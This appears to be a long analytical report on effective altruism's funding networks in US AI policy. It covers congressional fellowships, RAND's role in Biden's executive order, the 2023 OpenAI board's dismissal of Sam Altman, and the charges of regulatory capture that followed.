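Levine and Zwetsloot both pointed out that TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) also paid for technology fellows in Congress, as Horizon did. On 3 December, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) showed that AAAS had taken money from the AI industry itself.

The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised its chief executive and also advised OpenAI. At a dinner in July 2023, he told the head of AAAS that its next class of fellows would arrive too late for the debate on AI. He then asked friends at AI companies for money. Within about two months, AAAS had set up a special group of six fellows, who worked for Heinrich, Rounds, three other senators and the Senate Banking Committee. The law firm Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors*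 (2023) had reported the appointments in September as a way to deepen lawmakers' understanding of AI.

| Programme | Who paid | Fellows | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAS, main programme | Mostly the federal government, science foundations and nonprofits | More than 270 in Congress and agencies in 2023 | Long-standing rules to limit corporate influence |
| AAAS, AI group | About 35% from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia; the rest from foundations, nonprofits and individuals | 6, all in the Senate | Companies could not choose fellows or offices |
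| TechCongress | Foundations such as Knight and Ford; no corporate money since about 2021 | Nearly 100 since it began in late 2015 | Wary of applicants who want to work on only one technology |
| Horizon | At first, Open Philanthropy | More than a dozen in October 2023 | Says it does not screen for beliefs or direct fellows to offices |

By Stretton's rule, the AAAS group had a clearer conflict of interest than Horizon, because companies that Congress was considering regulating paid part of its salaries. He compared this to Bank of America or Chase funding staff who worked on the Banking Committee. The companies funding the AAAS group said, much as Open Philanthropy had, that they took no part in selecting or placing anyone.

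TechCongress had the best claim to independence. Its founder, Travis Moore, once needed help with a cybersecurity bill as a congressional aide and found nobody to ask except a big technology company. Yet these programmes had some financial ties. Horizon gave AAAS $150,000 towards the AI group, and Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of grant data, also lists $240,000 from Horizon to TechCongress and $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists.

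Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had built a comparable network earlier, and Politico had investigated that too. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), a report for the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center, summarises the findings. Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, Schmidt Futures, had indirectly paid the salaries of several people in the White House science office. The office's lawyers urged one official to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded. Schmidt also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which called for hundreds of millions of dollars in extra federal spending on AI, while he held stakes in companies that stood to benefit. The commission opened its meetings and records to the public only after the privacy centre sued. Venkatasubramanian said that Open Philanthropy was following "the same playbook",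 though Schmidt's personal financial interest was far clearer than anything Bordelon found at Horizon.

Congress needed these outsiders because it had stopped paying for its own expertise. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and staff budgets had tightened since. Moore said two-thirds of his fellows wanted to stay in Congress but fewer than a third could. Three years later, lawmakers still relied on fellows and industry briefings, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that a technology industry nonprofit had flown a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet Google, Nvidia and other companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws.

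### RAND and the executive order

Jason Matheny became chief executive of RAND, one of America's oldest think tanks, in 2022 after leaving the Biden White House. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 and $10 million for biosecurity in May, and Matheny could spend both grants as he saw fit. Together they are the "more than $15 million" cited in most news reports. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, he used the April money for a training programme in technology policy and a research fund.

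The real total for 2023 was much higher. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million in October, the month President Biden signed the order. Tax data in Grantable's *The Rand Corporation* show about $26.7 million in gifts from Good Ventures that year, and $39.3 million for 2023 and 2024 together. Open Philanthropy kept giving after the bad publicity. Its *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* describes a $6 million grant to RAND's technology and security centre as a follow-up to support in July 2024.

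Matheny had held a formal role at Anthropic since September 2023 as a trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the company's directors and eventually a majority. The arrangement bars trustees from having a financial interest in the company, and RAND said it had reviewed Matheny's position for conflicts. But Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended the October gift for Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board at the time, so an Anthropic director was recommending a grant for an Anthropic trustee to spend at his discretion. This was a poor arrangement even if neither man profited, because both had a duty to Anthropic while RAND was advising the government on how to regulate it.

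Matheny left the trust that December. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) quotes Anthropic's explanation that he wanted to pre-empt conflicts with RAND's policy work. That was a good reason to leave, but it applied equally in October.

RAND's researchers were promoting regulation well before the order. On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist who had worked with Matheny in the White House, emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several people at the Omidyar Network, a group that eBay's founder set up. He wrote that about 40 congressional staff from both parties had already received the plan. He said it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". Hiday confirmed the email and said the plan was not yet final.

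Lawmakers' offices could use the plan while the public and potential critics could not read it. Still, people in Washington circulate unfinished proposals all the time, and a document that 40 staff members have seen is hardly secret. The email was also sent in the same month that Open Philanthropy made its first grant to RAND that year. Hiday said the foundation's money did not influence RAND's recommendations, and the timing alone does not show that it did.

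Bordelon's mid-December article was about the order itself. According to a 2024 letter from Senator Ted Cruz to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), the article reported that Alstott and others at RAND gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were especially involved in Section 4, which contains the reporting requirements. A RAND spokesman described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. The Washington Examiner reported that Matheny had told staff at an internal meeting in October that RAND's analyses had "informed" a key executive action due the following week. In 2025, RAND told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that its researchers had supplied technical expertise when policymakers asked for it (*Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*).

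These accounts agree that RAND helped but differ on how much. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's Senate testimony that September. The overlap suggests that RAND had influence, but RAND was not the only source of such ideas. Sella Nevo, who ran a small biosecurity centre at RAND, told VentureBeat in *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* that the order's rules on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained AI system, had appeared months earlier in voluntary commitments the White House announced. Nevo also said that advising policymakers "is literally what we do" and objected to Politico's "conspiratorial tone."

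He was right that this is normal work for a think tank, but some of his colleagues were uneasy. Bordelon had obtained a recording of a meeting at which employees raised concerns, and *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023) reports that some worried RAND had become a vehicle for the movement's ideas. Hiday answered that strict guidelines stop any funder from influencing RAND's analysis. They may well do so, but a funder has no need to interfere if the chief executive it gives money to has similar views. The Washington Examiner made much the same point in 2026 about CSET, Matheny's previous think tank. RAND's drafting was the clearest case of policy influence in the series, but nobody showed that Open Philanthropy had directed it.

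### The culture clash

The last article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, was the most hostile and had the weakest evidence. It relied on more than half a dozen sceptical AI and biosecurity researchers, several of them anonymous. One called the movement's arrival "an epic infiltration". Another said that officials were coming to accept existential risk through sheer repetition. Those who asked for anonymity feared losing money from funders linked to effective altruism. Their fear is some evidence for Bordelon's claim, in his interview with Schreckinger, that Open Philanthropy's spending had a chilling effect on critics. But their anonymity prevents readers from checking who they were or whether any funder had ever punished one of them.

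Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers, said on the record that her former superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed researchers to frame problems as catastrophic to win grants from Open Philanthropy. The centre replied that its work on large-scale biological threats long predated the foundation's first grant in 2016, and that Open Philanthropy had not funded it to work on existential risks. Connell's account is specific enough to take seriously, but it is one person's claim, and the centre disputes it.

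Other passages covered effective altruists' group houses, polyamory and supposed fondness for using three initials, like "SBF". Connell called the movement a "cult". All this is irrelevant to whether a licensing law is a good idea, but it probably made the article more memorable.

Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied that data on catastrophes is scarce because they have not happened yet, and that experts well outside the movement now took the risks seriously. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation and an ally of the movement, said it deserved credit for preparing years before anyone else was interested. The article contains evidence against its own claim that effective altruists were "dominating" the debate. Representative Ted Lieu was noncommittal when a campaigner from the Future of Life Institute pressed him to restrict open-source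 AI, and the economist Robin Hanson had heard that the newcomers were struggling because people found them arrogant and out of touch.

### Why this network attracted more attention

When Schreckinger asked what was wrong with a think tank being close to the government, Bordelon said that Matheny's and Alstott's moves from the White House to RAND were not necessarily uncommon. He saw "the bigger issue" as their links to an ideological movement that was also closely associated with the leading AI companies. Schmidt was a more familiar kind of figure, a rich man whose foundation and investments had aligned interests. Effective altruism had a name, an alarming prediction about human extinction and a famous disgraced donor, and Bordelon's October article introduced it as a movement that Bankman-Fried had made famous.

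A better reason for the attention was that one foundation was paying for fellows in Congress and for several of the think tanks that Congress consulted. In September 2023 Alstott of RAND and Dewey Murdick of CSET testified at the same Senate hearing about threats from AI. Open Philanthropy was a major funder of both institutions. The two witnesses may have reached their views independently, but the shared funding was worth knowing about, because a senator could reasonably have taken them for unconnected experts who happened to agree. Schmidt's network and the AAAS group raised similar questions about money, but every senator at least knew the names of the companies behind the AAAS fellows.

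The movement's leaders had also described their strategy in public. In a 2017 talk to effective altruists, which Fox News reported on eight years later, Matheny spoke of "low-hanging fruit within government positions" and said that even fairly junior jobs could carry great influence. He also recommended working at think tanks and government contractors. RAND says his interest is in encouraging talented young people to enter public service, and the fact that he spoke at a public conference is evidence against a conspiracy. But because he had described the strategy openly, reporters did not have to guess whether the placements were part of a plan.

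The timing of the articles also drew attention to the funding. The Horizon article appeared 17 days before Biden signed the order, and the RAND article came out a month after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, which had put effective altruism in headlines around the world. VentureBeat's reporter had just published a straightforward story about a RAND report on protecting model weights. After reading Bordelon's article, she wrote a second story about the ties that the report's authors had to effective altruism, and apologised for missing them the first time.

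## Was the OpenAI board crisis caused by effective altruism?

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive. Two of the four directors who removed him had close ties to effective altruism, and within days investors and columnists blamed the movement. Later evidence, much of it given under oath, suggests that the directors acted mainly because they no longer believed what Altman told them. Effective altruism still helps explain who sat on the board and why so many people found it easy to believe that the movement was to blame.

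### Five days in November

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it added a for-profit company to raise capital, but the nonprofit's board stayed in charge of both. The independent directors held no shares, and their duty was to OpenAI's mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence, a better-than-human form of AI, benefits all of humanity. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, the company's charter let the board halt the attempt to build it.

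By autumn 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Helen Toner of CSET, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Several directors had left, including LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman in March, so four votes made a majority.

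On the Friday, Sutskever and the three independent directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned.

Altman's allies spent the weekend negotiating for his return, but the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered Altman and Brockman a new research division. By Monday afternoon more than 95% of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter threatening to quit unless both men came back. Sutskever apologised for his part and signed too.

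The board gave in on 21 November. OpenAI later confirmed that the new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only one of the four to keep his seat. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer.

### The directors' ties to the movement

Before the dismissal, OpenAI had claimed that none of its directors were effective altruists. Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, written the week of the dismissal, rejected that claim but also found that the news site Semafor had overstated the board's links to the movement. Semafor had reported that three of the six directors had "deep ties" to effective altruism, but the evidence supports this for only two.

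| Director who voted to remove Altman | Ties to effective altruism | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Once led Effective Altruism Melbourne; worked at Open Philanthropy; then at CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded | Strong |
| Tasha McCauley | Sat on the board of Effective Ventures, which housed the Centre for Effective Altruism | Strong |
| Adam D'Angelo | Worked with Dustin Moskovitz at Facebook; sat on the board of Moskovitz's company Asana | Thin |
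| Ilya Sutskever | Shared the movement's worry about advanced AI | Thin |

DailyAI's *Harry Potter and the Effective Altruists running OpenAI* (2023) also mentioned Toner's role in Melbourne and McCauley's at Effective Ventures, which shows that reporters could find these roles within days.

Obsolete searched effective altruism's main web forum and found Toner's name 87 times, McCauley's 24 times and D'Angelo's not at all. None of the long-standing effective altruists its writer asked thought D'Angelo was one of them. Semafor's evidence about D'Angelo was his business connection with Moskovitz and an unsourced statement that he had repeated the movement's concerns about AI. But Altman also had a business connection with Moskovitz, as an early investor in Asana.

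Fear of advanced AI does not separate the two sides either. Sutskever and D'Angelo had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in May 2023, but so had Altman and Murati. If the signature were a sign of effective altruism, Altman, whom the board dismissed, would count as an effective altruist too.

### Why people blamed effective altruism

Semafor criticized effective altruists' competence more than their doctrine, saying the movement had a "strange detachment from practical expertise" and that its followers were better at message boards than boardrooms. This criticism fits badly with half of the majority that removed Altman, since D'Angelo had co-founded and run a large technology company and Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI.

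Investors and executives were blunter. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had made the first venture investment in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" in *OpenAI’s Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. He also mocked Toner's job title at CSET as the sort of credential that makes people wrongly think they understand business. He may still be right, but his large financial stake in Altman's return is a good reason to want evidence beyond his word.

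Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that if this was an "EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had "torched $80B of value". "Decel" is a derogatory term for people who want to slow AI down. Although his remark was conditional, people repeated it as an accusation. In *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, Roberts (2023) quoted it on the Monday and compared Altman's fall with Bankman-Fried's a year earlier. Roberts acknowledged that it was hard to know how much the movement had contributed, but predicted that its reputation would suffer.

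The comparison with Bankman-Fried was poor. As Obsolete pointed out, effective altruists had failed to act on warnings about his dishonesty, while at OpenAI they were attacked for acting on similar warnings about someone else. Obsolete also noted that Semafor's article brought up Bankman-Fried's place in the movement without mentioning that he had been Semafor's biggest outside investor.

It was reasonable at first to suspect that the dispute was about safety. At a staff meeting the day after the dismissal, Sutskever said the board had needed to act to make sure OpenAI built AI that benefits all of humanity. Some employees took this to mean that Altman had been moving too fast. The board had given the public no more specific explanation, so people inferred its motives from what they knew about the directors.

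But that Saturday, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the decision was not a response to anything in the company's safety practices and blamed a breakdown in communication. On Sunday night Shear wrote that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". Lightcap supported Altman and the board had just appointed Shear, so they had different reasons to slant their accounts. Their agreement makes both accounts somewhat more credible.

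### What the directors and witnesses have said since

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to investigate Altman's removal. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the previous board's decision resulted from a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. WilmerHale also concluded that the previous board's statement of 17 November had accurately described its reasons. The firm found that the board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

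OpenAI never published the report, and Fortune (2024) noted that the summary does not explain what had destroyed the trust. The committee that hired the firm consisted of Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back. OpenAI was also preparing to sell more products, so it had an obvious interest in hearing that safety was not the problem. But the former directors Toner and McCauley agreed with the summary on the main point. In a joint statement carried by KION, they said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

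Toner gave details that May in a podcast interview, as reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). She denied that a technical breakthrough had frightened the board and accused Altman of years of withholding information and sometimes "outright lying". She said the directors had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched. In October 2023 Toner had co-published a paper that compared Anthropic's approach to safety favourably with OpenAI's. Altman was furious, and by Toner's account he then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board, when they were already seriously discussing firing him.

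A lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders and its main early donor, then produced testimony from the other people involved. Sutskever gave a deposition on 1 October 2025. He had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, which he opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss him. He sent the memo as a disappearing email and withheld it from Altman, who he thought would find a way to end the discussions.

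Several details in the deposition are evidence against a plot by effective altruists. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and was waiting until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. He rarely dealt with Toner or McCauley during 2023. He thought D'Angelo, who had the weakest ties to effective altruism of the three, had probably asked for the memo. Sutskever had also supported removing Toner at one point, because he considered the paper about Anthropic close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director.

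The deposition also showed how little the board had checked. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had heard one allegation, about why Altman left his previous job at the start-up investor Y Combinator, from Murati, who had heard it from Lightcap. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it, and he did not recall any director talking about interviewing the witnesses the memo named. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

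The jury heard some of that firsthand when the case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Murati testified by video that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Toner said there had been "no one single cause" but a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, and that the process started when Sutskever confided in her. Sutskever confirmed writing the memo (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). He said he had changed sides only to try to save the company.

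Altman disputed all this, telling the court that there had been misunderstandings and that "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). The jury rejected Musk's claims (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but those claims were about OpenAI's turn from charity to business, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman lied to the directors.

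We can explain the dismissal without settling that, because the explanation depends on what the directors believed. Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and the company's own investigators agree on what that was, despite their different interests. Toner and McCauley were defending a decision after which they lost their seats, Sutskever regretted his part in it, and the company wanted to vindicate Altman. Their agreement is much stronger evidence than anything the first commentators had.

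### What remains of the safety and ideology explanations

The dispute about Altman's honesty was partly a dispute about safety, because the directors could not supervise safety if they did not trust what he told them about it. Murati also testified that Altman had told her, wrongly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board. Asked whether she thought he was telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Sutskever's memo had included the same episode. However, someone who was not an effective altruist could also object to a false statement about a safety review.

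The best evidence that ideology mattered is what Toner said after Altman's dismissal. By Sutskever's account, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be contrary to its mission. Toner answered, in effect, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but thought it was definitely false then. Toner's reading is defensible because the nonprofit's legal duties were to humanity, not to the company's survival, but few conventional directors would have said this to executives.

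Toner's and McCauley's votes were as necessary as the other two. Independent directors from ordinary corporate backgrounds would have seen the same memo in their place, and might well have lost confidence in Altman too. But they would probably have been slower to risk a planned employee share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and quicker to hire outside help. Effective altruism may have made the board more willing to act on its distrust, although it did not create it.

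Critics also pointed to Anthropic, a rival company with many personal links to Open Philanthropy. In November 2023 The Information reported that the board had approached Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a merger and replacing Altman. Sutskever testified that the directors discussed the merger with Anthropic's leaders that weekend, that he opposed it, and that Toner seemed the most supportive. Toner publicly disputed his account, according to the Marketing AI Institute. The talks were very brief and ended because of practical obstacles.

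The suspicion is understandable, because a merger would have handed OpenAI to people with close ties to Toner's former employer. However, The Information reported that the board had approached four executives about the job. The others were Shear and two ordinary technology executives: Nat Friedman, who used to run the software site GitHub, and Alex Wang of the data company Scale AI. The board therefore seems more likely to have dismissed its chief executive without lining up a successor than to have planned a handover to Anthropic.

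Effective altruism's bad reputation may have contributed more directly than its ideas did. The Wall Street Journal reported soon afterwards that worries about the movement had affected OpenAI's internal politics for months, especially after a jury convicted Bankman-Fried on 2 November, and that some of these worries centred on Toner. If so, the movement's reputation had given people at the company another reason to want Toner off the board before Altman's dismissal, just as she and the other independent directors were deciding whether they could trust him.

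### How a board with full legal power lost

WilmerHale confirmed that the directors had broad discretion to dismiss Altman, and no investor had a vote on the board. The directors still agreed to his return within five days because the company's value depended on employees who could leave.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had offered Altman, Brockman and any departing staff a place at Microsoft to prevent OpenAI's collapse and protect Microsoft's investment, according to California Insider. The offer meant that employees who might have hesitated to resign could threaten to do so at little risk. They also had money at stake, because Altman's dismissal had derailed the planned share sale.

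Not everyone who signed the letter was loyal to Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety, according to a trial report carried by Sarkariforms. The 95% figure is therefore not a good measure of how many staff thought the board was wrong about Altman. Once most people expected the company to fall apart, even staff who shared the board's aims had a reason to want him back.

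The directors made their position worse. They acted quickly, without warning major partners or hearing Altman's side, and WilmerHale found that they had not foreseen this would destabilise the company. Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. He later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience in "board matters". The directors had a 52-page memo of allegations but published only one sentence. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a reconstruction by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, likewise concludes that they failed to persuade executives and staff.

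Better preparation would have helped, but it might not have been enough. According to Platformer, the board could never have won a fight with such a popular chief executive, even if it had explained itself well. A board with the power to appoint and dismiss executives still can't make engineers stay or investors keep funding the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the same weakness, since electing directors gives it no control over the company's staff or funders.

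The losing side had less influence at OpenAI for some time. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 alongside three new directors, mainly from business and large institutions. In May, Jan Leike, who had led a safety team with Sutskever, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team. But the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, has since appointed Paul Christiano to its board and its safety committee. He once advised Open Philanthropy and has far closer ties to the AI safety field than D'Angelo has had.

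### From the boardroom to the policy debate

The directors' other jobs connected the crisis to Washington. Khosla had singled out Toner's position at CSET, and Semafor described McCauley as a RAND scientist. By the time Politico's article on RAND appeared that December, people who followed technology news knew effective altruism as the group that had supposedly almost destroyed OpenAI. A later Senate letter also mentioned McCauley.

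Opponents of AI safety quickly extended their criticism of the board to the field's whole policy network. Infonomena's *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI* described AI safety as an industry of think tanks, consultants and philanthropies, and accused effective altruists of "government rent seeking", meaning the use of government for private gain. Nothing that happened at OpenAI that weekend was evidence of this, because the directors had tried to restrain a company from inside and had not asked the government for anything.

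Sympathetic writers worried about the same association. Platformer, which thought the directors were right to care how AI gets built, wrote that they had made "AI safety folks" look like "laughingstocks". If people from this community could not run a board of six, critics could ask why anyone should trust them to design rules for an industry. It is fair to question Toner and McCauley's judgement on these grounds, but their judgement has little bearing on whether developers of powerful models should have to report to the government.

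Others drew the opposite lesson, that companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* argued that the nonprofit's safeguards had failed under financial pressure. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, a major funder of AI safety, told Semafor that the crisis showed the "fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and that the world should not rely on them. Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (Kachwala, 2024) reported that OpenAI's board replied that it agreed AI needed effective regulation.

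This was probably the best policy argument the field gained from the episode, but it came from the two people the episode had discredited most. It also came six months late. Until Toner spoke at length, the story of reckless altruists circulated without a detailed answer from the directors.

Later evidence only partly corrected that story. WilmerHale's findings were widely covered, but that same month an analyst told CIO Dive that "adults" were now in charge, replacing academics and technologists who may have had "esoteric agendas". In June 2025, Fortune (2025) still described the dismissal as a matter of leadership and communication "particularly regarding AI safety". That description is defensible after Murati's testimony, but it is not what WilmerHale found. After Sutskever's deposition, Sun (2025), in *OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details*, wrote that the crisis "wasn't ideology"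 but a failure of governance. Ortutay and O'Brien's report from the trial described the dismissal at length without mentioning effective altruism.

Lawyers were still raising people's ties to the movement. At the same deposition, OpenAI's attorney asked Sutskever whether Toner and Holden Karnofsky had been associated with Open Philanthropy, and whether Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. Sutskever said yes to the marriage and was vaguer about the rest. His own lawyer objected that the questions were irrelevant and a waste of time.

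## Were the charges of capture and doomerism justified?

Critics of the AI safety field usually made several charges at once, and each needs to be tested separately. Politico's October 2023 article on Horizon, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, contains four. The critics it cites feared that the rules the field favoured would protect leading AI companies from competition, that one funder and one doctrine were setting Washington's agenda, and that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from harms AI already causes. They also said there was little evidence for the extinction risk. "Doomer", a mostly hostile label for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause human extinction, is relevant only to this last charge.

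| Charge | Claim | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory capture | Licensing and reporting rules would serve OpenAI and Anthropic, not the public | A policy that harms the public, and evidence that company influence produced it |
| Ideological capture | A group with a shared doctrine controls AI policy | Evidence that its money and people, not its arguments, set officials' priorities and shut out rival views |
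| Distraction | Attention to extinction displaces attention to present harms | Less concern, time or money for present harms than there would otherwise have been |
| Speculation | Warnings of catastrophe lack evidence | A lack of observations or sound arguments that make catastrophe more likely |

### Licences and the largest companies

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) uses a very broad definition of regulatory capture from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. Almost all successful lobbying would count as capture under that definition. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, use a stricter definition, which requires that the policy go against the public interest and result from industry influence on policymakers.

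In 2023 the charge of capture was mostly about licensing. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed requiring companies to get a government licence to work on advanced AI. Jason Matheny of RAND recommended licensing to the House Science Committee, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security supported it, and Sam Altman had urged Congress to adopt it. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher, argued that licensing would entrench existing monopolies because only a few companies could cope with it. She worried that experts funded by Open Philanthropy could help bring this about.

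The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wanted far less regulation than Raji did, made a similar argument. He borrowed the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", named after two groups that supported American bans on selling alcohol. Baptists wanted the bans for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted them because they profited from selling alcohol illegally. In Andreessen's version, people who sincerely fear AI are the Baptists, and AI executives who want protection from start-ups are the bootleggers. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists.

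The theory explains how sincere people can help produce a self-serving law, but it doesn't show that they did so here. Andreessen also had an interest of his own, because his firm invests in AI start-ups. In 2023 the firm announced it would fund political candidates who shared its views on technology. Wei and colleagues doubt that some businesses' complaints about capture are sincere, and cite Andreessen and his firm as examples.

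Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said that rules for the most advanced models would do the opposite of what Raji feared. He said they would impose costs "specifically for companies that already have vast resources" and give an advantage to start-ups building less dangerous systems, which would be exempt. Politico reported that many AI experts disagreed.

The answer depends heavily on whether a rule exempts small developers. Suppose compliance costs every developer $5 million a year, regardless of size. The revenues below are invented.

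| Developer | Annual revenue | Cost if the rule covers everyone | Cost if the rule exempts small developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $2 billion | 0.25% of revenue | 0.25% of revenue |
| Small | $20 million | 25% of revenue | Nothing |
| Small, after growing past the threshold | $50 million | 10% of revenue | 10% of revenue |

If the rule covers everyone, the large developer could gain. Suppose the cost drives the small developer out of business and the large one takes over its $20 million of sales. A profit margin above 25% on those sales would more than repay the $5 million. If the rule exempts small developers, only the large one pays, as Levine said. But a developer that grows past the threshold pays 10% of its revenue while the large one still pays 0.25%, so Raji's worry still applies to companies about to become serious competitors.

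That burden matters less as training becomes more expensive. An economist told Wei and colleagues that worries about regulatory barriers to entry made no sense for "billion-dollar training runs". $5 million would be 0.5% of the cost of a $1 billion run.

Licensing restricts competition more than reporting does, because an official can delay or refuse a licence. The plan that Jeff Alstott of RAND sent to congressional staff in April 2023 was meant to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI, so limiting who could build it was part of the purpose. Raji was therefore right that licensing would probably leave fewer companies at the frontier. Whether that would harm the public depends on how dangerous the systems are, and the two sides disagreed about that.

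### What the companies asked for

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies closest to Open Philanthropy, disagreed about licensing. Altman supported it, but Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in June 2023 that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for new barriers against competitors in recent decades. It adds that they have often used existing regulations to their advantage, and that lawyers, media companies, the health care industry and other groups might also try to sway an AI regulator.

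In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 anonymous interviews with policy experts, including congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and grantmakers. They did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them said this was not yet a goal because developers had yet to make their products commercially successful. Most did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

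The experts also described how companies exert influence. In 15 of the 17 interviews they mentioned agenda-setting, or shaping the problems and solutions that officials consider. For example, companies warned that regulation would make America lose its race with China, and offered their own voluntary safety policies as a model for the law. In 13 interviews the experts mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, including private meetings and dinners. In ten they mentioned influence over academics, who often depend on companies for money and computing power, and in nine they said that companies withheld information officials needed.

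Wei and colleagues also cite a finding that industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. Horizon's dozen or so fellows were a small group by comparison. A former congressional staffer told them that extra technical expertise in Congress sometimes makes the most extreme regulation less likely.

The study's sample was small and not random, and Wei was a fellow at the RAND technology centre that Open Philanthropy helps to fund. The researchers examined only corporate influence, so their results are not evidence against the charges about Open Philanthropy.

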